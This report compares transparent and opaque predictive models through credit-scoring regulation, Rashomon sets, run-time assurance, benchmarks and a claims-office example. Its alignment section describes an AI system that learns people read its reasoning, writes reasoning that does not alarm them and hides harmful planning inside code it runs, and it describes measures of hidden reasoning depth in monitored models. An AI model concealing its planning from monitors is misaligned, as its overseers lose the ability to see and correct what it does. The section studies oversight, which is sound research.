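The choice of summary matters as much as the choice of policy. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a manager who scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their résumé has gaps. The company can ask about only one of these. Degrees vary more among the applicants, so a summary based on degrees describes more of the score's average behaviour. But the company and the manager already agree about degrees and disagree about gaps, which may be more common among women. The company therefore does better to ask how the score treats gaps, even though the answer describes less of the score.

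The same logic would apply to an ombudsman overseeing the claims office. If the office has less work when appeals are misfiled, a description of how the classifier treats letters that might be appeals would be more useful to the ombudsman than a description of how it treats post in general.

The model leaves out some of what makes oversight difficult. In it, the summary is always accurate, the lender does not want to hide anything in the part of the score that the summary misses, and the limit on what the regulator can learn is fixed. But if organisations choose how opaque their models are, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, a lender that wanted to avoid scrutiny could build a more complicated score than it needed.

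### The credit test

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues took about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the lender's scoring model on 80% of the files and kept the rest for testing. The model used boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict from 518 features of a borrower's credit history whether the borrower would default within two years. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

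The regulator in the first test wanted a smaller gap between minority and other borrowers. The score did not use a borrower's group, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. A general summary covered the five variables that best predicted repayment, and a targeted summary covered the five that best predicted a borrower's group.

| Lender's score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error (lower is better) |
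|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable linear model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable linear model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

An unconstrained lender would have approved non-minority borrowers 4.5 percentage points more often than minority borrowers. The general summary cut the gap to 0.9 points and the targeted one cut it to almost zero. Both constrained scores predicted repayment better than either five-variable model. The general summary relied on past payment problems, such as the share of accounts on which a borrower had ever fallen behind, while the targeted one relied more on access to credit, such as the average limit on a borrower's cards.

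The targeted constraint narrowed the gap but raised the lender's squared error by about 10%, to the same level as a logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score.

Targeting helped much less in a second test, where the regulator cared about a downturn. The researchers added 50,000 rejected card applicants and assumed that all of them would default in a downturn and none otherwise. The score's squared error in the downturn was 0.178 without a constraint and 0.156 with either summary. Variables that predict default in general also identified the people at risk in a downturn, so targeting the summary added little. In good times, both constrained scores predicted worse than the simple model the lender would have chosen for itself, with errors of 0.123 and 0.125 against 0.104. A lender that expected good times might therefore have preferred the simple model.

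### Many good models, some of them simple

The case for complex scores depends on how much accuracy simple ones give up. Rudin and other researchers at Duke University have worked on a mathematical argument for her view that the loss is often very small. They start from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

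Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where L is the average error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is a tolerance. If the best letter classifier gets 4% wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 5% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

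A packing argument shows that a large Rashomon set contains simple models. It starts with a class of complex models, such as deep decision trees, that includes a class of simple ones, such as shallow trees. The distance between two models is how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs, and the argument assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ are placed inside the Rashomon set, each ball is centred on a good model and so contains at least one simple model. These simple models are all different because the balls don't overlap, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of balls that fit inside it.

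The argument requires the simple models to lie close to the good complex ones throughout the set. If the simple models are all in one part of the larger class, the set may contain none of them. The error measure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs changes its error only slightly. Otherwise a simple model could be very close to a good one and still predict badly.

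The result depends mostly on the closeness assumption. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, so does the best one, and smoothness makes that neighbour nearly as accurate, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters more when nobody can guarantee closeness. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this by imagining someone picks the simple models at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are nearly as good as the best, 526 random picks guarantee with 99% probability that the simple class will do nearly as well. If only 0.1% are that good, it takes 5,156 picks. They acknowledge that real simple classes aren't random samples and that most of their conditions are hard to verify.

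They suggest checking instead whether several quite different learning methods reach about the same accuracy. If so, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Training one kind of model repeatedly is less informative. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) estimates Rashomon sets from repeated training runs with random variations, which find only the good models that the chosen procedure can reach. A team that trained 100 neural networks this way would learn little about whether a good short rule list exists.

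### The argument from noise

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon ratios. They call data noisy when the inputs don't fully determine the recorded outcome. For example, whether a claimant returns to work within a year depends partly on events that no form records, and clerical mistakes add more noise. They cite estimates of label noise in real datasets ranging from 8% to 38.5%.

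Their argument has four steps. Noise makes any given model's errors more variable. This variability widens the gap between the model's performance on its training data and on new cases. An analyst who notices the gap switches to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one, and by the packing argument some still simpler models probably do too. The researchers observed the last step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

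The second step weakens as data accumulate. In their bound, the main part of the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many records halve it. A national agency with millions of records therefore has less need to restrict its models than a hospital with a few thousand.

These assumptions are most plausible for tables of meaningful features with uncertain outcomes, such as records used to predict reoffending, loan default or readmission to hospital. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts such data with problems in vision and language, where the input usually determines the answer (such as whether a picture contains a chair) and very complex neural networks dominate. From 2007 she worked with noisy data herself, predicting manhole fires in New York City from dispatchers' trouble tickets and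 electrical records dating back to the 1880s. No complex method beat logistic regression, and power engineers could follow the simpler model, which let them help her team find problems in the data.

Data without noise don't always need a complex model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a standard collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method works well, because the digits are so distinct. But when a complicated function generates the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Anyone explaining an existing opaque model faces this second situation, since the labels to reproduce are the model's own outputs. A post-hoc explanation will usually lose some fidelity to that model, even when a separate simple model could have predicted the real outcomes as well as the opaque one.

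Having many good models also limits what a transparent model's reasons can show. On a credit dataset with 23 features, where a readable model matched the opaque ones in accuracy, Rudin and colleagues found that boosted trees depended most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk. The readable model depended more on how many credit inquiries she had made in the past six months. A lender using the readable model could tell a rejected applicant exactly what had counted against her, but not that the data required a rejection, because an equally accurate model might have accepted her.

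### How both results can hold

In the credit test, simple models were less accurate for a lender, but the Duke researchers argue that on noisy data they generally needn't be. Both can be right, partly because they mean different things by "simple". In the credit test, a simple model is a linear one with five variables. Rudin considers plain linear models too simple for most such problems and has in mind short decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. A curve can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't do.

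The credit data partly support her. A linear model with all 518 features had a squared error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees and far below the 0.1103 of the lender's five-variable model. Most of the five-variable model's disadvantage therefore came from the missing variables, not from its linear form. But nobody can take in 518 weights at once, so the larger linear model isn't readable either. Blattner and colleagues got similar results when they allowed 10 or 20 variables, but they report no comparison with a short optimised tree or an additive model. Such a model might have closed the gap, though these models don't always do so. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a readable additive model scored 0.900 against a black box's 0.917 on a measure where 1 means perfect ranking.

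The two theories are also linked mathematically through the right-hand side of the regulator's condition, which measures how far the best simple score falls short of the regulator's ideal. Where the Rashomon argument applies and the regulator's ideal is close to the most accurate score, this shortfall is nearly zero, and the regulator loses almost nothing by insisting on transparency. Where the shortfall is large, a complex score with a targeted summary is likely to serve the regulator better. Neither theorem establishes which kind of dataset an organisation has, so someone still has to build the simple model and measure its performance.

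The claims office needs to know whether eT must be higher than eO to justify the opaque model. Suppose a readable classifier had the same 4% error rate as the opaque one, but clerks caught 50% of its errors and only 40% of the opaque model's. With the opaque model, 400 more errors a year would go uncaught, costing the office an extra $80,000 before the cost of monitoring.

The argument from noise gives little reason to expect a readable classifier to work for letters, since a careful reader can usually tell an appeal from a change of address. One might still work if the categories are as distinct as the handwritten digits. Rudin and colleagues would allow an opaque model where there is no practical way to build a readable one. A forecast of who will return to work within a year, by contrast, would mostly use facts such as age, diagnosis and past jobs, and the outcome depends heavily on chance,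 so the office should try a short tree or an additive model before it pays to monitor an opaque one.

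## What the surrounding rules can and cannot guarantee

The break-even test depends on the share of errors that clerks catch and the yearly chance of a large failure, and the claims office can hardly estimate either. Designers can sometimes make both numbers matter less by surrounding the opaque component with readable rules that limit the harm whatever the component does. They then prove properties of those rules instead of the model.

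### Checking each output

This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whatever its source, and could accept a false theorem only if the kernel itself had a bug. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, uses a neural network to propose steps and Lean to check them.

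Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. People translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand, and such translations can contain small errors. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose the claims office wants a proof that an award, meaning the weekly rate minus deductions, never falls below zero. If the formal statement uses natural numbers, the proof is trivial and Lean accepts it, but the office's payment software uses ordinary subtraction and can still produce a negative award. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions and axioms behind it. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

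Few tasks have so complete a test. The office's limits on awards, for example, leave open which of the permitted awards is right.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A checker that rejects an output leaves the work undone, so the system also needs a fallback. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general way to provide one, the Simplex design, and uses sorting a list as one example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is easy to verify. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then makes one pass through the result to check that it is in order. If it isn't, the slow program takes over. For 1,000 items, the fast program needs roughly 10,000 comparisons and the slow one up to about 500,000. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, usually quickly, but the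 schedule has to leave time for the slow program.

Machines that move need a different kind of check, because a single steering command is rarely right or wrong by itself. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits. For many systems they do this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that the simple controller always reduces. If every state with V ≤ c is safe, the simple controller can recover from any of them. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while V stays well below c, and switches to the simple one before V reaches c.

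For example, a warehouse vehicle that travels at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs up to 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle twice a second, the vehicle may travel another metre between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is within a margin of 3 metres. It will sometimes stop the vehicle when the opaque controller was about to steer round the obstacle, and the operator accepts that delay in return for the guarantee.

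Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Aviation engineers now call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a practice for it, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. A manufacturer that follows it can use a function too complex to certify in the ordinary way, as long as the monitor, the switch and the backup meet the level of assurance the aircraft requires. This is useful for neural networks because ordinary certification involves tracing code to written requirements, which nobody can do for individual weights. The practice is voluntary, but a manufacturer still has to persuade the aviation authority to accept it for a particular aircraft.

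A fallback also has to be available for as long as it might be needed. When the number of appeals suddenly drops, the claims office can send all post to clerks, as the earlier calculation assumed. About 400 letters arrive each working day. If the clerks can sort only 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after 60 working days a new letter waits 20 working days before anyone sorts it. An office with a 20-day limit would therefore have about three months to repair the model.

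### Using a prediction with a limit on the loss

An algorithm can also use an opaque model's prediction while limiting the harm if that prediction is wrong. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018) show how in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*. In one of their problems, someone needs equipment for an unknown number of days and can rent it by the day or buy it. The claims office might face this choice with an extra scanner during a backlog.

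Suppose buying costs as much as 100 days' rent. Without a prediction, the office can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the backlog reaches day 100, the office pays the equivalent of 199 days' rent, when buying at once would have cost 100. If the backlog ends sooner, the office pays only rent, which was the cheapest option. The office never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost under this rule, and no other rule that fixes the purchase day in advance has a noticeably better guarantee.

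Now suppose a model predicts how long the backlog will last. The algorithm has a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the prediction. If the model predicts a backlog of at least 100 days, the office buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, the office buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

| Prediction | Actual need | Cost in days' rent | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
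|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | Under 100 days | Rent for the days used | The same | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |
| None, buy on day 100 | 100 days or more | 199 | 100 | 1.99 |

The ratio is at most 1 + λ when the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is. Here those bounds are 1.5 and 3. The second bound would hold even if someone had built the model to mislead the office. But the office could have guaranteed a ratio of at most 2 without any model, so if it cares only about the worst case, it should ignore the prediction.

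Whether the model saves money depends on how often its predictions are right. In a backlog of 200 days or more, the office pays 149 after a right prediction and 299 after a wrong one, against 199 without the model. If p is the share of right predictions, the model saves money on average when 149p + 299(1 − p) < 199, so p must exceed two thirds. In a backlog of under 100 days, the model can't save anything because the simple rule already achieves the lowest cost, and a wrong prediction may lead the office to buy a scanner it hardly uses. The guarantee limits the loss even if nothing is known about the model's accuracy, but the office needs evidence of that accuracy to know whether it will gain.

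Lowering λ improves the bound for correct predictions but weakens the worst-case bound. At λ = 0.1 the bounds are 1.1 and 11, and both approach 2 as λ approaches 1. If the office buys on day k after a prediction of a long need, its ratio is (k + 99)/100 when the prediction is right and (k + 99)/k when the need ends on day k. Buying earlier lowers the first ratio and raises the second.

### Facts that the rules cannot check

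Each of these guarantees depends on something the rules can express and measure. Lean has a formal statement, the vehicle has a distance, and the office can count the days for which it has needed a scanner. If the vehicle's distance sensor is itself a learned component that reads an obstacle 2 metres away as 6 metres away, the monitor does not trigger the brakes. The vehicle then hits the obstacle even though every rule worked as intended. Investigators have found this pattern in real accidents.

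The claims office's classifier is this kind of component, because the rules treat its label as fact. Proofs about the network itself wouldn't help. For instance, even if a proof showed that small changes in a scanned page never change the label, the label could still be wrong.

Rules can check some of the facts if the office also gets them from a second source. For example, a hand-written rule could send a letter to a clerk if it contains the word "appeal" but the model has given it another label. This rule would miss an appeal from a claimant who writes only that the office got her money wrong. The office could also write to each claimant to say how it recorded her letter and ask her to reply if that is incorrect. This check doesn't rely on the model, but claimants have to open and understand their post for it to work.

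Designers can also restrict what the component can reach. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that opaque algorithms are compatible with functional transparency and control, and that restricting resources and information at a component's boundaries constrains its capabilities. The classifier receives a letter and returns one label from a fixed list. A fault in it can misdirect post, but it can't issue payments or read other files.

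### Whether danger collects in the opaque part

Such restrictions are harder to rely on when the component is far more capable than a letter classifier. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, disagree about whether most of the danger in a mixed system lies in its opaque part.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Steven Byrnes considers an agent in which one component only predicts, learning a model of the world from its prediction errors, while other components learn from rewards and choose actions. Byrnes is slightly optimistic that careful designers could keep the predictor from doing anything dangerous. One reason is that the correct answers in its training are fixed before it guesses them. GPT-3, for instance, learned by guessing the next word of existing texts, so influencing the world could not have improved its guesses.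 Another reason is that training adjusts weights by calculating derivatives through the network's intended operations. If the predictor happened to exploit a hardware fault that made its errors look smaller, this procedure would have no systematic tendency to reinforce that behavior, whereas trial and error would.

The first reason weakens once people act on the predictions and train the model on the results. Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. The model gradually stops predicting falls. Something similar could happen in the claims office if a model forecast which claimants would soon return to work and staff then reviewed their claims more strictly. Some would lose their benefits, the records would show that their claims had ended, and the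 next round of training would treat the forecasts as correct. Byrnes suggests either keeping such results out of the training data or giving the model information about what people did with its predictions. The office's rules could require either approach.

A critic commenting on the essay objected that training might produce a predictor with real-world aims even if nothing rewarded them, because such a model could be the simplest one that predicts well. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should predict equally well and be simpler still. The critic thinks the abilities that prediction requires, such as searching over strategies, may already make a model able to plan. Byrnes doubts this but isn't certain, and he is less optimistic about deep neural networks than about predictors with a more readable structure. No experiment has settled the question.

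Byrnes thinks the complete agent would be dangerous by default, even if he is right about the predictor. He sees the main problem in the components that assign value to outcomes and choose plans, and he calls a proof that the predictor is harmless an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the agent is harmless. In his view, a component's role in the system matters more than whether anyone can read it.

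Making the planning readable would therefore help most. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language agents already plan in a readable way. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model for tasks such as planning and stores its goals in ordinary language. People can predict its actions much as they predict each other's, from what it apparently wants and believes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems: rewards that fail to capture what designers want, goals that fit the training cases but not new ones, and systems that nobody can interpret.

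The argument requires the language model, which is still opaque, to act on the stored text as a human reader would expect. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay asked why it didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model, a problem that had led the researcher Paul Christiano to propose burdensome protections for a somewhat similar design. The philosopher Yum objects that systems which reliably do as they are told would also serve malicious users. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. A readable plan therefore doesn't protect against a person who writes a harmful goal into it.

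Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic about readable plans. He argues that a capable enough system would learn that people read its reasoning and would produce reasoning that doesn't alarm them. When worrying plans disappeared, its operators might conclude that their training had worked. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy suggested modelling such a system as a readable core connected to an opaque "envelope", a computer that the core can program. People reading the core would notice if it planned something harmful openly. But its readable steps might contain only an instruction to run a program and an abstract reason for running it, while the harmful planning happened inside that program.

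This concern applies to systems whose readable layer can write and run code or hand open-ended tasks to another model. Someone reading that layer can see that it handed over a task, but not how the other program carried it out. The claims office's rule book doesn't have this problem, because it can't write programs for the classifier to run.

### How much can happen between readable steps

The dispute partly depends on how much reasoning a model can do before writing any of it out. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. The model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which later passes take as input. Because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text.

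Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step. To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the longest path between readable points. Operations that can run in parallel count once, so adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their small example, a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, has a depth of 9. The first layer takes 2 steps, for a multiplication and an activation (a simple function applied to each result). The second takes 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation. The output takes 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

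For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the smallest version examined and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. These are upper bounds because a shorter arrangement of the same computation may exist, and finding the shortest is generally impractical. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text length adds only 8 steps. Feeding the network's internal state back into it, without writing any text, would add a whole pass each time, so a thousand passes through the smallest model would come to roughly 4.5 million steps.

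The result depends heavily on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "readable" has no precise technical definition. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given step, or whether training pushed that information towards text that people would write or approve of.

The bound for DiffusionGemma, another Google model, depends heavily on whether people can read its intermediate results. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, passing both tokens and lists of numbers from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 steps if nobody can read what passes between revisions, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If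 people can read it, the bound is 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model typically uses 12 to 16.

To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the lists of numbers to the information in a few likely tokens at each position. Keeping the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not reduce the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. Many of the tokens were guesses at the final text at or near that position, although the top-eight version also kept many that made no sense. This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a large hidden channel for these tests. Engels and colleagues caution that models with other designs or training could be much more opaque.

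Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since proposed a stricter definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Under it, a step is readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, still uses only outputs whose meaning comes from that training, and has not been altered to treat them as another kind of data. Researchers can apply this test to a design before training the model. DiffusionGemma fails it because of the lists of numbers, even if researchers later learn to read them. Sheffield and colleagues welcome efforts to read them but expect such work to become less effective as models grow.

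Their definition also counts any function of two 32-bit values as a single step. With this change and some further reductions, they bound the smallest Gemma 3 model at 1,954 steps instead of 4,490. Both figures are for the same model, so bounds from the two papers can't be compared directly.

A high step count doesn't always indicate much hidden reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation adds 100 steps twice in each of 61 layers, for a total of 12,200. Each of these calculations handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out a plan, and Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. A low count can also mislead, because their measure treats the chain of thought as readable even if further training has made it incomprehensible. They chose this approach because they want a figure that developers can know in advance.

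OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. They think extra depth may have contributed but say the cause is unclear. A depth limit would not help the claims office, since a classifier can mistake an appeal for a change of address without a long chain of reasoning.

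## Benchmark comparisons of transparent and opaque models

Rules around a component can limit its harm, but they don't show whether it has to be opaque. The break-even test depends on the difference in error rate between a transparent model and an opaque one. To measure it, someone has to train both on the same records and test them on the same new cases. Published comparisons range from no measurable gap to a gap of almost a fifth of the whole scale, depending mostly on the data.

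### Tables of recorded facts

Transparent models do best on tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or diagnosis. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten models on 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. The models had to identify respondents who reported ever having had a heart attack. The transparent candidate was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with some extra terms for pairs of features. A reader can look up how much each answer added to a person's score.

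The researchers compared it with models including CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and TabICL, a foundation model for tables. Developers train such a foundation model in advance on other tables, and it then predicts outcomes in a new table from example rows without further training. The researchers scored every model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

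| Model | All 39 features | Without two leaked features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Before the test, Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided to treat a shortfall of less than 0.005 as no real loss. With the leaked features removed, the boosting machine trailed CatBoost by 0.0009, a difference of about nine correctly ordered pairs of people in every 10,000. The foundation model did no better than CatBoost and took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

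This is strong evidence for one kind of table. The survey's heart attack cases were all people who had survived one and knew about it, so the result concerns recognising past heart attacks, not predicting future ones. The winning transparent model is also less readable than a short rule list. A reader can check a single score by adding up its parts, but few people could keep 37 features and their interactions in mind.

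### When the data contain the answer

The scores in the table differ more between columns than between models. Two of the 39 features were a chest CT scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. Doctors often record these because of a heart attack, so including them gives a model part of the answer, a problem called target leakage. Removing the two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than fifty times the gap between CatBoost and the boosting machine.

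Leakage can easily be mistaken for an advantage of the model. If one team reports 0.893 for a new neural network after keeping the angina question, and another reports 0.843 for a readable model after removing it, nearly all of the difference comes from that choice. The same could happen in the claims office with a forecast of who will return to work within a year. The date of the last payment reveals many of the answers, so any model that receives this column will beat one that doesn't.

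Leakage helped all ten models about equally in the heart study, but it can help some models more than others. A flexible model can pick up leaked information by combining columns that reveal little separately, such as a file number and a scanning date, while a short rule list would miss it. The opaque model would then win the benchmark but lose its advantage in use, when that information isn't available yet. A transparent model can also rely on leaked information, but an analyst who sees that one column dominates its score has a reason to ask where that column came from.

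### Where opaque models win

Opaque models clearly outperform transparent ones on some tabular datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested three opaque and two standard transparent models on seven public datasets. It compared them by macro F1, which combines the share of a category's members that a model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right, then averages over the categories. The table gives the best result for each kind of model.

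| Dataset | Best opaque model | Best of logistic regression and decision tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

The gaps are smallest for credit and departing customers, where much depends on events that no table records. This is consistent with the argument from noise. So is the large gap for forest cover, since terrain largely determines what grows on it and the dataset has 581,012 records. The argument fits the gesture results less well, because even the best model scored only 0.638. That gap is more likely to exist because the useful information lies in combinations of many sensor readings, which a small tree or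 a weighted sum can't capture.

These gaps would probably be smaller if Elhadri and colleagues had included an explainable boosting machine, because their table compares strong opaque models with fairly basic transparent ones. They also tested their own design, which scored 0.878 on forest cover and 0.634 on gestures. It trains a neural network, separates the network's internal signals into features, and searches for short rules that describe the training cases in which each feature is most active.

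The paper calls the result fully interpretable, but it doesn't meet this report's definition of a transparent model. A reader can follow the final sum of features, but the network still computes each feature. The rule for a feature describes it only approximately, and for some features the search finds no rule. A single forest prediction uses 115 active features on average.

### Choosing the transparent model

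A fair comparison needs a good transparent model, and there are many to choose from. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, counting four methods twice because they can both predict a number and choose between two categories. It included no opaque models, so it can't show how much performance is lost by choosing transparency, but it helps an analyst avoid a weak transparent model.

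On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, ranked lower, but the difference in raw scores was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear models were among the weakest.

The 79 datasets with two categories produced no such order. Boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the other models' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which model would do best from properties such as the number of records, the number of features and how much the categories overlapped, and largely failed. Sorting letters is a classification task, so the claims office would have to train several readable models before concluding that none was good enough. A supplier's accuracy figure for a single decision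 tree would be little evidence for that conclusion.

Billa and colleagues also tested the methods under distribution shift. When the task was to predict a number, they removed a quarter of the outcome range, such as the highest values, from the training data and tested on that quarter. Boosting machines, symbolic regression and a third additive method kept their lead, while decision trees fell in the ranking. A tree predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest outcome in that data. When the task was to choose between two categories, the researchers changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two and again found no clear order. These rankings are relative, so all the methods may have become too inaccurate to use.

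### Letters, images and speech

Unlike the columns of a table, the individual pixels of a photograph have no meaning on their own. A 200 by 200 pixel photograph contains 40,000 brightness values, and a reader would learn nothing from a rule about any one of them. Even Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate for images.

The spam dataset represents text as a table. Its columns record how often certain words and characters, such as exclamation marks, occur in each of 4,601 e-mails, and how long the longest run of capital letters is. Logistic regression scored 0.921 on this data, a neural network 0.945 and boosted trees 0.957. The table doesn't record word order, so "I want to appeal, not complain" and "I want to complain, not appeal" would produce the same row. A model that takes whole sentences as input can use this difference, so the gap between transparent and opaque models could well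 be larger for the claims office's letters than for spam.

The office could also use a language model to fill in the columns for each letter, such as whether the writer disputes a decision and whether she gives a new address. Readable rules would then determine the category. For example, a letter that disputes a decision would be classed as an appeal, even if it also gives a new address. A clerk could check each entry against the letter.

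This design moves the opaque step but doesn't remove it. If the rules use five answers and the model gets each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, all five will be right for 86% of letters (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Some wrong answers won't change the category, so the final error rate may be much lower than 14%. The office would have to measure that rate and compare it with the error rate of a classifier that assigns the category directly from the letter. Even if the direct classifier made fewer errors, the form might be the better choice, because clerks could catch more of the form's mistakes. For telephone calls, speech recognition would add another opaque step before the questions.

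### Letting rules decide what they can

An organisation can use different models for different cases. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) applies readable rules before an opaque model. For a yes-or-no decision, a case that matches any rule in a positive set gets a yes, and a case that matches rules only in a negative set gets a no. The opaque model decides the remaining cases.

Wang and Lin define the system's transparency as the share of cases decided by rules. Their training procedure balances transparency against the number of errors and the number of conditions in the rules. It needs only the opaque model's predictions and the correct answers, so an organisation can add rules to a model whose supplier discloses nothing about how it works.

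In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) let the user accept a rule's answer or ask for the opaque model's. The most accurate rules come first. In their introductory credit example, accuracy falls by 0.2% when rules decide 40% of cases, by 0.3% when they decide 70%, and by 2.8% when they decide all cases. The paper gives no dataset for these figures, which are best treated as an illustration.

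Pan and colleagues' example on juvenile delinquency uses data from a survey of 4,023 young people. They report how many cases each of four rules covers and how accurate the rule and the opaque model are on those cases. Readers can use these figures to calculate the accuracy of the whole system as the user adopts more rules.

| Rules in use | Share of cases decided by rules | Accuracy of the whole system |
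|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.4% |
| One | 83.7% | 89.4% |
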